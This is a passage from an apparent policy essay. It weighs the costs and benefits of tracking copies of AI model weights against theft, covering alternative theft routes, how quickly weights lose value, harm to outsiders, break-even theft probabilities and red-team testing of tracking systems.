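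The condition about easier routes is the hardest to meet for weights. Suppose tracking blocks a fifth of thefts, but half of the thieves it blocks get a similar model some other way. Tracking then prevents only a tenth of the harm, which is just enough to break even in the first example.

A thief could instead steal the methods for training a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million are only a few lines of code, according to TechRider's *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice”*, a Romanian news report. A register of weights doesn't cover these secrets, but the thief would still have to train a model, which takes money, chips and time.

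Distillation, which requires only the model's answers, is another route. Brundage thinks people sometimes overstate how well it works. He notes that nobody had conclusively shown that the Chinese company DeepSeek partly distilled its R1 model from OpenAI's o1, and that even if it did, R1 still did worse than OpenAI's best models on various tests. By contrast, someone who stole the weights would have the whole model. So the other routes reduce the benefit of tracking weights without eliminating it.

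Counting stored files also won't detect a thief who copies a file and leaves the original, as Whitworth did with the Navy's cipher keys. The records therefore have to cover copying, key releases or data transfers.

The next condition is that the organisation uses the record to respond, which is largely within its control. Quist cites an account that when agencies asked the US Justice Department to investigate a leak, the department often began by asking how many people had had access. If the answer was several hundred, it would probably not investigate. Even an accurate access list may therefore be of no use if it is that long. A list of 20 people would be more useful, particularly if someone has the authority to suspend an account or isolate a server the same day.

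In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked incident response plans third for cost-effectiveness. Their ten most important areas included protocols for auditing AI companies, ranked seventh, but not a register of copies. Registers could be part of such audits, but the ranking suggests that a developer with little money should not start by building an elaborate one.

How long weights stay valuable is uncertain. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considered a future in which training stops growing and developers improve their models mainly by spending more on running them. Stolen weights would then be worth only what the thief saved by not training an equivalent model. That saving had been falling about fourfold a year as chips and methods improved. At that rate, weights worth $1 billion would be worth

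$500 million after six months and $250 million after a year.

A developer that checks once a year will discover a theft six months late on average, by which time the model has lost half its value. With daily checks, the developer could respond while the model was still worth almost as much as when it was stolen. If training continues to grow, each new model may be worth more than the last, but older models will still become cheaper to reproduce.

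Ord adds that a thief running the model on the scale of a leading company would still have to pay for the computing, which might cost far more than training did. This expense makes theft less attractive to a commercial rival, but it's much less of an obstacle to a group that needs the model for one cyberattack.

Organisations should also stop tracking secrets that no longer meet these conditions. Quist suggested that officials might downgrade a Top Secret fact to Secret when more than, say, 1,000 people are authorised to know it. The obvious time to stop tracking a model's weights is when a more capable model is free to download, which is also when the EU code's security duties end.

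### Losses that fall on other people

A developer's cost-benefit calculation leaves out harm to anyone else. The victims of a cyberattack that uses a stolen model might have no connection to the developer, which might never compensate them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage developers to release models safely.

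*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) includes this harm by writing society's expected loss as

(1 + *e*) × *p* × *L*,

where *p* is the chance of a breach, *L* is the company's own loss and *e* is the harm to outsiders as a multiple of *L*. If outsiders lose three times as much as the company, *e* is 3 and the $50 million expected loss in the first example becomes $200 million. Tracking then has to prevent only 2.5 per cent of thefts to be worthwhile for society, compared with 10 per cent for the company.

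Suppose it would prevent 5 per cent. The company would spend $5 million to save itself $2.5 million, so it would sensibly refuse, even though society would gain $10 million from the same spending. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2018) describes this problem for cybersecurity in general, warning that rational private companies may underinvest in security because some of the harm falls on others.

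Secrecy could widen the gap. Brundage points out that the public might never learn that a company lost data, in which case users and national security could suffer while the company paid nothing. The company's own expected loss would then be lower than $50 million, and tracking would look even less worthwhile to it. The company could even see tracking as a drawback, because it might reveal an embarrassing theft.

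Governments can close the gap by paying for some of the security or requiring it. *AI Security Priorities* recommends public investment in measures that companies can't justify commercially. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* treats restricting how widely a company uses its AI as a second-best solution for a regulator that can't directly make the company improve its defences. Good records might give the regulator a better option, since it could use them to check the defences and ask for specific changes.

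But harm to outsiders doesn't justify unlimited tracking. If the stolen model is weaker than one that is already freely available, *e* may be close to zero. If the tracking system doesn't prevent any thefts or provide useful information, it has no benefit, however large the potential harm.

### Deciding without known probabilities

Nobody knows the true values of most of these numbers. The absence of any confirmed, public theft of model weights by December 2025 is less informative than it seems. Suppose ten developers had each held valuable weights for three years, with a 5 per cent chance of theft each year. The chance of seeing no theft in those 30 developer-years is

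0.95^30 = 21 per cent.

If the chance of theft is 1 per cent each year, the probability of the record so far is 74 per cent. This favours the lower figure, but not by enough to rule out the higher one, and some thefts may have remained secret.

A developer can avoid some of the difficulty by working backwards to the probability at which tracking breaks even:

probability = annual cost ÷ (share of thefts prevented × loss from a theft).

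If tracking prevents a tenth of thefts and a theft costs $1 billion, a $5 million system is worth its cost when the annual chance of theft is at least 5 per cent. For the basic register, which takes 2.4 work-years and costs about $480,000, the threshold is only about 0.5 per cent if it is equally effective. The developer then only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below 1 in 200, which is easier than estimating it exactly. For a leading model that several states want, the chance is probably above 1 in 200.

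The share of thefts that tracking prevents is also a guess, but a developer can test it by hiring a red team, specialists who act as attackers, to try to steal a dummy model. If the tracking system stopped 3 attempts out of 20, the best estimate would be 15 per cent, though the true figure could easily be anywhere from 3 to 38 per cent. Real attackers may also be more skilled or patient, and the test wouldn't show how many thieves tracking deters. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked better standards for such tests second for cost-effectiveness. Irregular, a company that sells these tests, helped design the study, although RAND had independent reviewers check it for bias.

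Costs are much easier to measure than probabilities. From the first day, a developer can record how many hours staff spend on the register, how many false alarms they investigate and how long researchers wait for approval. After a year, it might find that the true cost was $500,000 or $15 million. Assuming the same loss and share of thefts prevented, tracking would break even at an annual theft probability of 0.5 per cent in the first case and 15 per cent in the second.
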